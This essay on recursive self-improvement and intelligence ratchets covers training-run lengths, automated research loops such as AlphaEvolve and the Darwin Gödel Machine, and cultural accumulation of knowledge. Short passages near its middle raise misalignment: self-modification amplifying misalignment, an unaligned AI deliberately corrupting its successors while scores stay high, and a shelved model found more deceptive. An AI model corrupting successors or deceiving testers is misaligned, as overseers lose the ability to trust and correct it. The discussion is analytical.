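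A finite record cannot show which kind of growth is under way unless the form of the equation is already known, because both conditions in the theorem concern all later rounds. Faster growth in one stretch can offset slow growth in another. Ord still counts accelerating returns as some evidence for an explosion, but he also wants developers to track their generation times. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report these times, especially for pre-training and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. This seems a sensible addition to the estimates of *r*, since a company can time its own training runs much more easily than anyone can measure how quickly ideas are running out.

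### How short a round can get

AI research contains many loops of very different lengths. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that supplies its model with prompts and tools, in seconds. Improvements to pre-training take months to have an effect, because developers must first train a new model. New chips depend on manufacturing and construction cycles, which Chan and colleagues say take years. Ord allows decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, an advanced method of printing patterns on chips.

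The shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Ord doubts that a fixed model could keep improving its own scaffold for long. Eventually the model itself has to change, so the length of a training run matters a great deal.

Chan and colleagues put the longest current training runs at three months or more. Runs have been getting longer since 2020, by a factor of about 1.4 a year according to Epoch AI, whereas a singularity would need them to get shorter. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in *The longest training run* (2022) that there is an economic limit to their length, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and will overtake anyone whose run goes on too long. They put the limit at 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI later put it at about nine months and expected leading systems to reach it around 2027.

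The same reasoning suggests that training runs would get shorter during an intelligence explosion, because a model trained for months would be obsolete before it was finished. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They point out that current run lengths are a compromise between costs and deadlines, and that developers could choose a different one. If software improvements made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish a run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a stronger model.

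If each training run takes a fraction *k* of the time of the one before, the total time for infinitely many runs is the length of the first divided by 1 − *k*. With a first run of two months, Eth and Davidson get a total of 20 months when *k* is 0.9 and eight months when it is 0.75. This meets Ord's condition on generation times, so they conclude that training would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Their conclusion also requires *r* to stay above 1 while developers use part of every gain to shorten training, which they say might not be possible.

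In the geometric series with *k* at 0.75, the twentieth run has to finish in about six hours and the fortieth in about a minute, and each run has to produce a better system. Developers also have to test what they have trained. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, lists rising validation costs among the possible limits on growth, and notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next.

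Davidson estimates the delay from retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. His central estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before its rate of progress doubles. Halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger if the explosion would otherwise have been very fast, since retraining could raise the number of doublings needed from one to two.

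That estimate assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also built a spreadsheet model of the case where AI suddenly starts doing all the research while a training run still takes 100 days. In one version, software reaches infinity after five months without retraining and after 16 months with it. Starting from 30-day runs cuts the 16 months to ten. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs have already become shorter or developers can get large gains without retraining.

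The spreadsheet cannot show whether training time would prevent a singularity, because it has no minimum generation time. Its training never stops, and every better algorithm immediately makes the rest of the training more effective. The model is useful for estimating a delay, but it ends in infinity because it leaves out the limit that Ord thinks matters most.

Chan and colleagues are more cautious about training, and say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold research back. Developers can repeatedly improve the same model through post-training, or train more efficiently to reach a given level of ability with less training, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

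Their timetable allows 17 months to reach a tenfold pace, enough for only five or six three-month training runs in sequence. By the end, efficiency would be doubling every two weeks, or more than six times during a single run, and the model in training would miss most of those improvements. The timetable can hold only if runs become much shorter or if most gains reach the AI researchers without a new run. Some gains can, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model, but pre-training improvements mostly require a new run.

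### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and he describes four phases an explosion might go through if they reach a minimum. For example, suppose each generation improves ability by 20%, generations take six months at first, and none can take less than a week.

1. People do the research. Growth is exponential, and ability doubles about every 23 months.
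2. AI takes over more and more of the work, and each round is 10% shorter than the last. Growth is super-exponential. After 31 rounds and nearly five years, a round takes about a week, and ability is 285 times what it was.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again but much faster, with a doubling about every 27 days.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling. The gains shrink, and the curve flattens into a plateau.

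Without the one-week floor, this series would have reached a singularity about ten weeks after the second phase ended. With the floor, ability would grow about 13,000-fold in the following year if it hit no ceiling. A forecaster who fitted a curve with a singularity to the second phase would describe most of that phase well but be wrong about what came next.

The third phase depends on each round continuing to add the same percentage. Ord finds this quite plausible, but it requires returns to research effort to hold up. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows, the percentages will already be falling. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth at the floor would be linear.

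The plateau could come at very different heights. Ord lists several possible ceilings:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- There may be a limit to the intelligence that a given amount of matter and energy can support. The solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows.
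- The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm.
- Training data may lack information that nobody has written down, leaving a very intelligent system poor at some skills.
- The climb may stall earlier still, because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

A system might also become so large and complicated that the effort of managing it cancels out further gains. Two intelligence explosions could therefore stop at different levels, and neither would have to produce a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine.

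None of these ceilings has to be close to human ability. Eth and Davidson, like Chalmers, doubt that people are near the maximum. They add that the first AI able to automate its own development will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses by adulthood, which would leave room for greater efficiency.

A strict singularity looks unlikely, because the time needed for training runs, tests and experiments would have to shrink toward zero. This objection is stronger than the general one that nothing physical can be infinite, because it gives a specific reason for acceleration to stop, possibly well before AI reaches any limit on intelligence. It is not a strong objection to an intelligence explosion, however. If each generation took at least a week, there could still be up to 52 a year, and if each took at least three months, there could be up to four, each of which could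 be a large advance.

In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But he warns in his paper that progress could be dangerously fast even at a constant pace. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as ten years at the old rate.

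## What makes a series of gains a ratchet

Progress that speeds up once and then holds a steady pace may be a ratchet, but it is not an intelligence explosion. A mechanical ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch, called a pawl, that drops behind each tooth as it passes, so the wheel can turn forwards but not back. Something other than the pawl has to turn the wheel.

Levy's intelligence ratchet is a stronger idea, in which developing an AI above a certain threshold of intelligence "leads inexorably to AIs of ever greater intelligence". He was describing what other people fear about the singularity, and he did not say exactly where the threshold lies.

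The surrounding passage suggests that the threshold is the point where machines become more intelligent than the people who design them, which would make people obsolete as designers. In a footnote, Levy allows for an earlier start, because fairly dumb machines might learn or evolve their way past human intelligence. Existing self-improving programs have a much lower threshold. A program that rewrites its own code must be able to edit code, and if a bad rewrite destroys that ability, the program can't repair itself. Crossing this threshold makes further gains possible but doesn't guarantee them. The threshold can also depend on more than the AI, since Burtsev's reproduction number can rise above 1 just because a company reviews code faster.

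The word "inexorably" in Levy's definition is harder to defend. Chalmers made his conclusion conditional on the absence of defeaters, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, but Levy's definition has no such condition. Taken literally, the word would be wrong if people could decline to build the next generation. The gains might also run out even if nobody interfered. A more modest definition of a ratchet allows for both possibilities and can still be tested.

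### Three tests

A process is a ratchet if it passes three tests:

1. It makes a gain.
2. It does not lose the gain.
3. It starts from that gain when it makes the next one.

In a ratchet, each gain must build on earlier ones. Suppose ten programmers each make the same program 5% faster in a different way and keep separate versions. No gain has been lost, but the fastest version is only 5% faster than the original. If each had instead made the previous programmer's version 5% faster, the final version would be 63% faster than the original.

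None of the tests requires acceleration. A process that adds one point a year passes all three, and so does the series in which each gain is half the last and the total never reaches 120. Calling a series of gains a ratchet is therefore a much weaker claim than calling it an intelligence explosion.

Gains that accelerate but are not kept do not form a ratchet either. Suppose a system's score starts at 100 and rises by 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% in successive years, reaching about 333, before a failure in the fifth year sends it back to 100. If this keeps happening, progress accelerates for four years out of every five, but none of the gains last.

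Occasional losses do less damage, and how much depends on how often they come. If a system improves by 10% in each of nine rounds and loses half its capability in the tenth, it ends up 18% better than it started, compared with 159% if it had improved by 10% in all ten. If the loss comes every eighth round, the system slowly gets worse. Jones's equation has no term for losses like these, so the forecasts built on it assume that gains are never lost.

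It is reasonable to assume that gains in software will not be lost. A team's skills can disappear when its members leave, but a developer can copy code and weights and restore an old version if a new one fails. AI developers are therefore unlikely to lose a real gain by accident, and more likely to keep a change that was never an improvement.

### Who makes the gains

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The code for each record is public, and later contributors build on it, so the series passes all three tests.

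Levy's intelligence ratchet requires each improved system to help make the next improvement. This series of records is still only a trend, because the small model produced by each record does nothing to help set the next one. The contributors make the gains, and progress would stop if they lost interest.

Outsiders also supplied most of the ideas. In METR's breakdown, techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun contributed a factor of 1.6. A closed loop would have to generate the outside ideas itself. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged none of the four to be a deep idea, but cautioned that they looked much like recent human contributions and that four is too few to compare.

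Competitive pressure can also resemble a ratchet, because two companies that each fear being overtaken will not risk slowing down. But rivalry produces no improvement by itself. It gives people a reason to keep working and spending, and an agreement between the rivals could remove that reason. The agreement would not make a self-improving system any less able to improve itself. Competition can also drive gains that stored code and weights then preserve.

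### Programs that keep what works

Several AI systems now run small ratchets automatically. A program proposes a change, tests it, and keeps it if the score improves. Levy argues that recognizing a better human invention can be easy, since it may take little intelligence to see that one bow is better than another. An automatic test can make the same kind of comparison between versions of code, which leaves the language model with the harder job of thinking of changes to try.

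Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes one of the best-known examples. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. Gemini models then propose changes, and the system runs and scores each new version. Only top-ranked programs that work correctly go back into the pool from which later proposals start (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

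One result sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve uses to propose changes. The result made an important calculation in that training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The feedback is real but weak, because halving the training time would take 69 such savings in a row, and faster training does not by itself make Gemini better at proposing changes. Google DeepMind's announcement does not give a running cost or a point at which the gains levelled off, but it reports that this kind of optimisation now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in the design of Google's next AI chips.

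Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, built a simpler version in March 2026. His agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent kept 20 changes from 700 experiments, which together also sped up the training of a larger model. Critics said that automated tuning had existed for years. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. In a second round, he told it to look for ideas in the nanoGPT speedrun code, and it cut the larger model's training time from 1.80 hours to 1.65, though the agent itself did not change in either round.

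Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents could change only the optimisation method and a few related settings. Both beat the human record of the time. But when the researchers required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. The agents had made progress by combining and tuning methods that people had published. The researchers stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the work. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a loop that ran without human intervention and improved three public training programs, also by applying known techniques.

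The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Levy's idea, because the improved agent makes the next change. It began with one coding agent, built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code. The program then tests the new agent on software problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

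Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions, which help show what each part of the ratchet contributes. In one, the original agent did all the rewriting, so better agents never worked on their successors. This version improved early, but its gains soon tapered off. In the other, each agent built on the latest working version, with no archive to go back to. A bad rewrite therefore made later improvements harder. The full system beat both. This is small-scale evidence that letting an improved system make the next improvement adds something beyond keeping whatever works.

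The archive also keeps agents that score worse than their parents. Scores in the best agent's line of descent dipped at rounds 4 and 56, so keeping only improvements would have discarded two of its ancestors. A good ratchet can store its best result and still explore from worse ones.

The table compares five of these loops, including one that *TDAD* used to improve a tool for coding agents.

| Loop | Starting and best result | Work done | Where gains levelled off |
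|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20.0% to 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software | 80 rounds in about two weeks, with significant model fees | Not established after 80 rounds |
| *TDAD* | 12% to 60% of SWE-bench tasks tried | 15 rounds, 4 changes accepted | By round 5 |
| Karpathy's agent | 11% less training time on a larger model | 700 experiments in two days | Still improving in a second round |
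| Speedrun with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990 | About 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours | When the agents had no new human ideas to use |
| Speedrun with Claude Fable 5 | 3,290 steps to 2,726 | 811 experiments in 8.7 days | Half the gain came in the first day |

*TDAD* (2026) shows why gains can stop so soon. The most useful change was the first, which cut the agent's instructions from 107 lines to 20, and that cut can only be made once. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists "Agent Framework Saturation" as a critical negative result in its review of self-improving agents. Both findings fit Ord's doubt that a fixed model could keep improving its own scaffold for long.

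Later systems have raised the limit considerably. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent can compare its failures on several tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another line of descent. The system's score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 50.8% to 93.3% while its underlying model, a small Chinese one, stayed unchanged. The original Darwin Gödel Machine went from 14.2% to 30.7% on the same test, but it used an older model, so the method does not account for the whole difference. Because the newer system has less than 7 points left to gain, Polyglot can't measure how much further it could improve.

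The speedrun results from Fable 5 come from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which compares 18 models. Fable 5 saved 280 steps in its first day and 284 over roughly the next seven and a half days, so its rate fell from 280 steps a day to about 37. But stronger models got further in the same time. After 24 hours, Opus 4.8 had cut the run to 3,180 steps, Opus 5 to 3,045 and Fable 5 to 3,010. The best way to keep such a loop moving may be to give it a better model, which none of these loops can produce.

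### How a ratchet slips

A program that keeps every change that raises an agent's score can also keep changes that scored well by luck. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks, and the program tries 50 changes that make no difference, testing each on 25 tasks. The best of the 50 will score about 72% by chance. The program will record a gain of 22 points, but the agent will still solve only half of new tasks.

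Developers can guard against this with tests hidden from the loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², a system that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. The speedrun's rules require results too large to be noise, and *TDAD* locked its scoring program so the agent could not alter it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains also carry over to unfamiliar tests. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the original agent's score. When they swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

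A series of gains can also slip through loss of variety. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The models forgot rare things first, and their output grew narrower and less like the original data. If something appears once in every thousand sentences, for example, a sample of a thousand sentences has a better than one-in-three chance of missing it. A model trained on that sample never learns it, and neither do its successors, so losses accumulate the way gains would in a ratchet.

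Model collapse, which many people took as a sign that AI could not learn from AI, depends on throwing the old data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) examines what happens when each generation's new data replace the old data and when they are added to them. In the simple statistical model it analyses, replacement makes the error grow by the same amount every generation. If the data accumulate, the total error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, so it never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. Developers can therefore prevent collapse by keeping their old data, but to make gains they still need a way to pick out good new data.

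A search can lose variety as well. *Rehearse* (2026) describes a "confidence cliff" in automated research, in which a loop's judgement of what to try next becomes more committed and less reliable as its successes accumulate. Prime Intellect saw GPT-5.5 spend hours adjusting the same few settings. AlphaEvolve counters this by keeping different kinds of program in its pool.

Flaws also pass from one generation to the next when the test does not detect them. For months, a bug in the speedrun's code meant that one setting had no effect, and contributors kept building on that code until an AI agent called Station found the bug. Prime Intellect's agents rarely tried removing anything they had added. A thorough clean-up of Opus 4.7's best version saved about 20 steps, because some of the additions were making it worse.

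More serious flaws could spread in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their agents, but they warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intend). It could also make the code too complicated for people to understand. Ord raises the worse possibility that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. Capability could then keep rising without any score falling, while the systems became steadily less trustworthy.

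### A model held back

Suppose a company trains a model that is more capable than its last one, finds in safety tests that it is also more deceptive, and cancels the release. A couple of months later, the company releases a better-behaved successor.

A company that cancelled a model's release would only pause the ratchet. It would still have the model's weights and what its developers learned while making it, so it need not lose any gain in capability. It could also use the unreleased model to help build a successor. To break the ratchet, the company would have to give up both the model and the methods behind it, or stop building successors.

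The decision would resemble a properly working ratchet in one respect. Karpathy's program rejected 680 of its 700 experiments and continued from its best version. The company would also be rejecting a candidate, but its test would cover alignment as well as capability. Adding that requirement can slow the ratchet, but it makes the company less likely to build on a flawed model.

People can stop the ratchet as long as they can decide whether a newer model replaces an older one. It is less certain that they could keep making that choice. A company can withstand a two-month delay far more easily than one of several years, especially if its rivals keep releasing better models.

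## The cultural ratchet: knowledge that accumulates between minds

Human knowledge has grown for tens of thousands of years, even though people cannot save the contents of their minds the way a company can keep a shelved model's weights and code. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the process behind this growth the ratchet effect, or cultural ratchet. Someone improves a tool or method, other people copy it closely enough for the improvement to outlive its inventor, and a later inventor starts from the improved version. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes knowledge as building up over generations without any individual having to reconstruct the whole of it.

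Inventions move this ratchet forward, and faithful copying stops it from slipping back. Small differences in how accurately people copy have large effects. Richard Ngo gives an example in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, citing work by Lewis and Laland. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the expected length of the chain of learners is about ten people. Raising that chance to 95% doubles the expected length to about twenty. At 99.9%, it would be about a thousand.

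### Intelligence without culture

Levy argues that cumulative culture accounts for most of the difference between what humans and gorillas can do, and that a single human brain is not very much better at solving problems than a gorilla's. He thinks people are wrong to credit their species' success to intelligence. He calls that view the Martian model, after the film in which a stranded astronaut survives by working everything out scientifically. If he is right, a machine more intelligent than a person would not necessarily be better at solving problems in the world.

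His main evidence comes from explorers. In 1846, two British ships got stuck in the Arctic sea ice at King William Island. The crews were well equipped, and their commander, Sir John Franklin, was on his fourth Arctic trip. The local Netsilik Inuit considered the island rich in resources, but every member of the expedition died. A little more than fifty years later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island and survived, because the Netsilik taught him many of the skills he needed.

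To make an Arctic parka that holds heat but lets moisture out, someone has to stretch, scrape, moisten and again stretch caribou skins before sewing them together. People also wore three layers of stockings, each of a different design, and two kinds of boots. The central Inuit built snow houses that stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, with walls close enough to freezing that they did not melt. Generations developed these methods a little at a time, and Levy thinks no one person could have invented them all.

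His Australian example shows how copying can fail. In 1861, Aboriginal people gave members of the Burke and Wills expedition cakes made from the seeds of the nardoo plant. The explorers looked down on their hosts and refused further help, so they gathered nardoo themselves and copied what they had seen, grinding it and mixing it with water. But the Aboriginal cooks roasted the seed cases before grinding them, and the explorers left out this step. Their version satisfied their hunger but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

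Levy also describes a 1993 experiment by Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello, who showed children and chimpanzees how to pull sweets within reach using a rake with its tines pointing down. Many of the sweets slipped through the gaps. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat side, which worked much better, while the children tended to copy what they had seen. The chimpanzees made better use of their understanding of cause and effect in this task, but Levy infers that humans evolved to imitate so readily because copying local methods usually works better than reasoning them out.

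These examples are good evidence that culture matters to creatures of human intelligence. They are much weaker evidence about more intelligent creatures, because Franklin's men and the Netsilik were presumably about equally intelligent and differed in what they had learned. A gorilla raised among the Netsilik would not have learned to sew a parka, so a mind must also be able to absorb a culture. Levy accepts that intelligence is necessary, and that machines might do without some of the mental shortcuts that make people depend on each other. He concludes only that we should be wary of assuming that superintelligence would bring mastery over us.

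AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, surpassed human strategies without learning from human games. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues report in *Machine culture* that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovering strategies that people had developed and finding better ones. But the program had the exact rules of Go and could play a game in a fraction of a second at almost no cost. Franklin's crew could not rehearse an Arctic winter millions of times. Levy's argument is therefore strongest where trials are slow, expensive or dangerous, and weakest where a computer can run them.

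### Machines with a culture

Levy's second step makes the first less reassuring, because he sees nothing to stop AI systems from having a culture too. He expects that once they can accumulate knowledge as well as people do, faster processing will take them further, and that once they design their own successors, their abilities will grow rapidly. This cultural ratchet could work alongside the intelligence ratchet or instead of it. AI systems might adjust the habits that lead a population to adopt some innovations and ignore others. They might also simulate many versions of a culture and keep whatever worked, which would be much faster than testing them over the course of history.

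Language models make the first half of this step look easier than it did in 2016. Developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing, which Evans and colleagues call "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". The AIs that people are building therefore don't have to rely on raw intelligence alone. However, Levy notes that some cultural knowledge may be practical bodily skill that nobody can fully put into words, in which case a machine could not learn all of it by reading. Written instructions can also omit essential steps, and a nardoo recipe that left out the roasting would be dangerous.

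Levy gives some reasons to be cautious about the cultural ratchet. People can roughly compare the intelligence of a mouse and a human, but few would be willing to rank whole cultures, so it may be unclear what a "better" culture means. He answers that the argument requires only that some cultures let their members solve more problems in more fields than others do, as ours does compared with fifty years ago. He also concedes that we have little idea how to improve the process by which culture accumulates, and probably less than we have about how to improve intelligence, but he thinks experiments could overcome that.

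Another difficulty is that knowledge can go out of date. Levy quotes the biologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who say natural selection favours imitation when the environment changes, but not too quickly. In a stable world, instinct is enough, and in a very unstable one, what worked for one generation may not work for the next. Levy thinks the internet helps people imitate fast enough to keep up. But in a population of rapidly improving AI systems, much of the change would be in the systems themselves. A trick that made up for a weakness in last month's model might be useless or harmful in this month's, so the culture would need to discard knowledge quickly as well as store it.

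### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes a mathematical model of when a culture gains skill and when it loses it. In each generation, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most of them do worse. The typical learner ends up below that person by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. Learners also differ from one another, because they make different mistakes, guesses and experiments, and β measures how widely their results spread. A few may end up better than the person they copied, by luck or by insight. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is:

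change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from choosing the best of *N* results, which grows with *N* because a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional learner. (The logarithm and the 0.577 come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long tail on the high side, which Henrich uses for the learners' results.) The population gets better at the skill if the gain is larger than the loss, but if the gain is smaller, the skill decays even though everyone is trying to copy the best person available.

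Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can keep a skill, e^(α/β − 0.577). When α is seven times β, this is about 616 learners. The table shows how this minimum depends on the difficulty of the skill, and how fast, in units of β, skill changes in populations of two sizes.

| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
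|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.87 | +1.48 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

A population that falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000 keeps improving at the easier skills but starts to lose the one with a ratio of 8. Henrich thinks something like this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools disappeared from Tasmania's archaeological record about 3,500 years ago and fish bones slightly earlier, but stone tools gradually improved. Henrich estimates that each skill in Tasmania had between 800 and 1,000 learners.

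Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject this explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They say bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on to do harder things, such as weaving baskets and building waterproof shelters. Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that tested population size alongside other possible causes of complex technology, and only two found the link Henrich's model predicts.

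Henrich had anticipated the suggestion that Tasmanians simply chose tools that suited their surroundings, noting that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder climate and used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. The Fuegians also had at least twice the population and regular contact with larger groups. The comparison makes Tasmanian technology look surprisingly simple, but it does not show that Tasmanians once had all the missing tools. The review of eight studies is also a serious problem for any general claim about population size.

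The dispute matters less for AI than for archaeology. Vaesen and colleagues object most strongly to the assumption that everyone finds and copies the best performer. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents, and the link between population and skill disappears in simulations where people learn only from a parent or copy whatever is most common. But AI agents can look up which program has the highest score and copy it, so the assumption could fit them quite well, at least for skills with a reliable score. They could still lose the benefit of a large population if their designers had them follow the majority.

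### Exact copies

Software changes Henrich's model most by making perfect copying possible. He notes that α and β are both zero in that case, so skill doesn't change, whatever the size of the population. A million exact copies of a model contain no more knowledge than the original. Perfect copying prevents losses, but skill can't increase until the copies begin to try different things.

Exact copying combined with varied attempts is much more powerful. Suppose a group of agents tries to improve a program, and α is again seven times β, so a typical attempt makes the program much worse. Henrich's learners have to pass on the best of their own results, even if all are worse than the original, whereas software developers can go back to the original. The table compares the two cases in units of β.

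| Number of learners | Average change if each generation must relearn the skill | Average change if the group can restore its best version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.42 | +0.001 |
| 100 | −1.82 | +0.09 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | +0.74 |
| 1 million | +7.39 | +7.39 |

With 100 learners, about 9% of rounds produce a better version and the rest change nothing. Progress is slow, but a human population of the same size would be losing the skill. There is no longer a minimum population, because even a single agent will eventually find an improvement. In very large groups, the ability to restore old versions hardly matters, because someone almost always beats the original. The right-hand column assumes that the group can tell when a change is an improvement, which is harder than it sounds because luck affects test results.

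Copies of one model may count as far fewer learners than there are copies, however. If a million copies all made the same attempt, *N* would be 1, and the average gain would be 0.001 instead of 7.39. Real copies do vary, because language models choose their words partly at random and developers can give them different instructions, but they share the same training and many of the same blind spots. If this halves their variety (β) and leaves α unchanged, the million copies gain only 0.34 a round, less than half of what a thousand fully varied learners gain.

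These numbers depend on Henrich's choice of curve, which puts no limit on how much better a lucky learner can be, and no one has measured α and β for AI agents. But they show why counting copies is a poor way to forecast the speed of a cultural ratchet. A developer might speed up the ratchet more by making its agents less alike than by running more of them.

Copying is exact only when the whole model is copied. Nobody can simply cut a piece of knowledge out of one model's weights and paste it into a model that was trained differently. One system usually has to write the lesson down or produce examples for the other to learn from, and some of it may get lost. Brinkmann and colleagues expect machines to improve the preservation of knowledge overall, because they can both store it and explain it, but warn that more knowledge can be lost between people and machines when their biases differ. AI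 culture would therefore combine exact copying within one line of models with something closer to human teaching between lines.

### Many minds instead of one

Evans and colleagues at Google expect billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents to become more capable together, much as a city grows. They think the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, in which one machine keeps getting smarter, is "almost certainly wrong". In their account, each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of organising minds and did not require better individual brains. Primates that lived in larger groups were more intelligent, language started the cultural ratchet, and writing, law and bureaucracy then built social intelligence into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how they affected the whole economy, but the system he worked in could do things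 that he could not.

AI agents can organise themselves in ways that people cannot. An agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy a different part of the work, and combine the results. A copy that gets stuck can do the same, and the group can disband once it has an answer. Evans and colleagues say that researchers have spent a century studying how size, hierarchy, specialisation and disagreement affect a team's performance, and that AI developers have used almost none of this work.

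Their experimental evidence comes from a study that two of them conducted with other colleagues on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out long chains of thought before they answer. The text often resembled a conversation among speakers with different points of view, who questioned one another, checked claims and settled disagreements. The researchers call this a "society of thought". They deliberately encouraged it and concluded, from how the models' reasoning changed, that it contributes to the models' better accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to hold such debates. Models rewarded only for correct answers also began to reason more conversationally.

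This is good evidence that argument can help a machine think, as it often helps people. It is weaker evidence for a cultural ratchet, because all the voices come from one model and their conclusions do not add to anyone's knowledge unless something saves them. The historical argument also has a gap. Even if every earlier leap was social, a future one might not be, since no earlier species could rewrite its own brain or copy it exactly.

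Some self-improving programs already pass lessons between agents. The Mendel Gödel Machine, for example, lets an agent learn from another line of descent. It is unclear how much this contributed to the system's gains, because its agents could also compare their own failures across tasks. The AI agents in the nanoGPT speedrun used published ideas well but made no progress without them, so they were poor at adding to the culture they drew on.

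Evans and colleagues conclude that the intelligence explosion has in a sense already begun. Their broad definition includes the debates inside reasoning models and the everyday use of AI at work, neither of which requires AI systems to design better successors. They also criticise policies aimed at a single all-powerful machine. That criticism is reasonable if the machine is never built, but a society of agents could still improve very quickly, and it might be harder to stop than one machine because no single developer would control it. They propose governing agents through institutions with defined roles and AI systems that check one another, as courts and auditors do among people.

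### Would AI systems need people?

Levy is optimistic about a cultural ratchet because he thinks AI systems would have a reason to keep people around. Groups reason best when their members disagree. A person tends to look for evidence that supports their theory and overlook evidence against it, but a rival is motivated to find the flaws. This bias can make a diverse group's thinking more thorough, even though it harms individual thinking. Groups without real diversity tend to become more extreme in their existing beliefs. AI systems could try to simulate other points of view, but Levy suspects it may be more efficient to consult people who actually hold them. To be consulted, people would need to be free and well enough to think about the questions the AI systems were pursuing.

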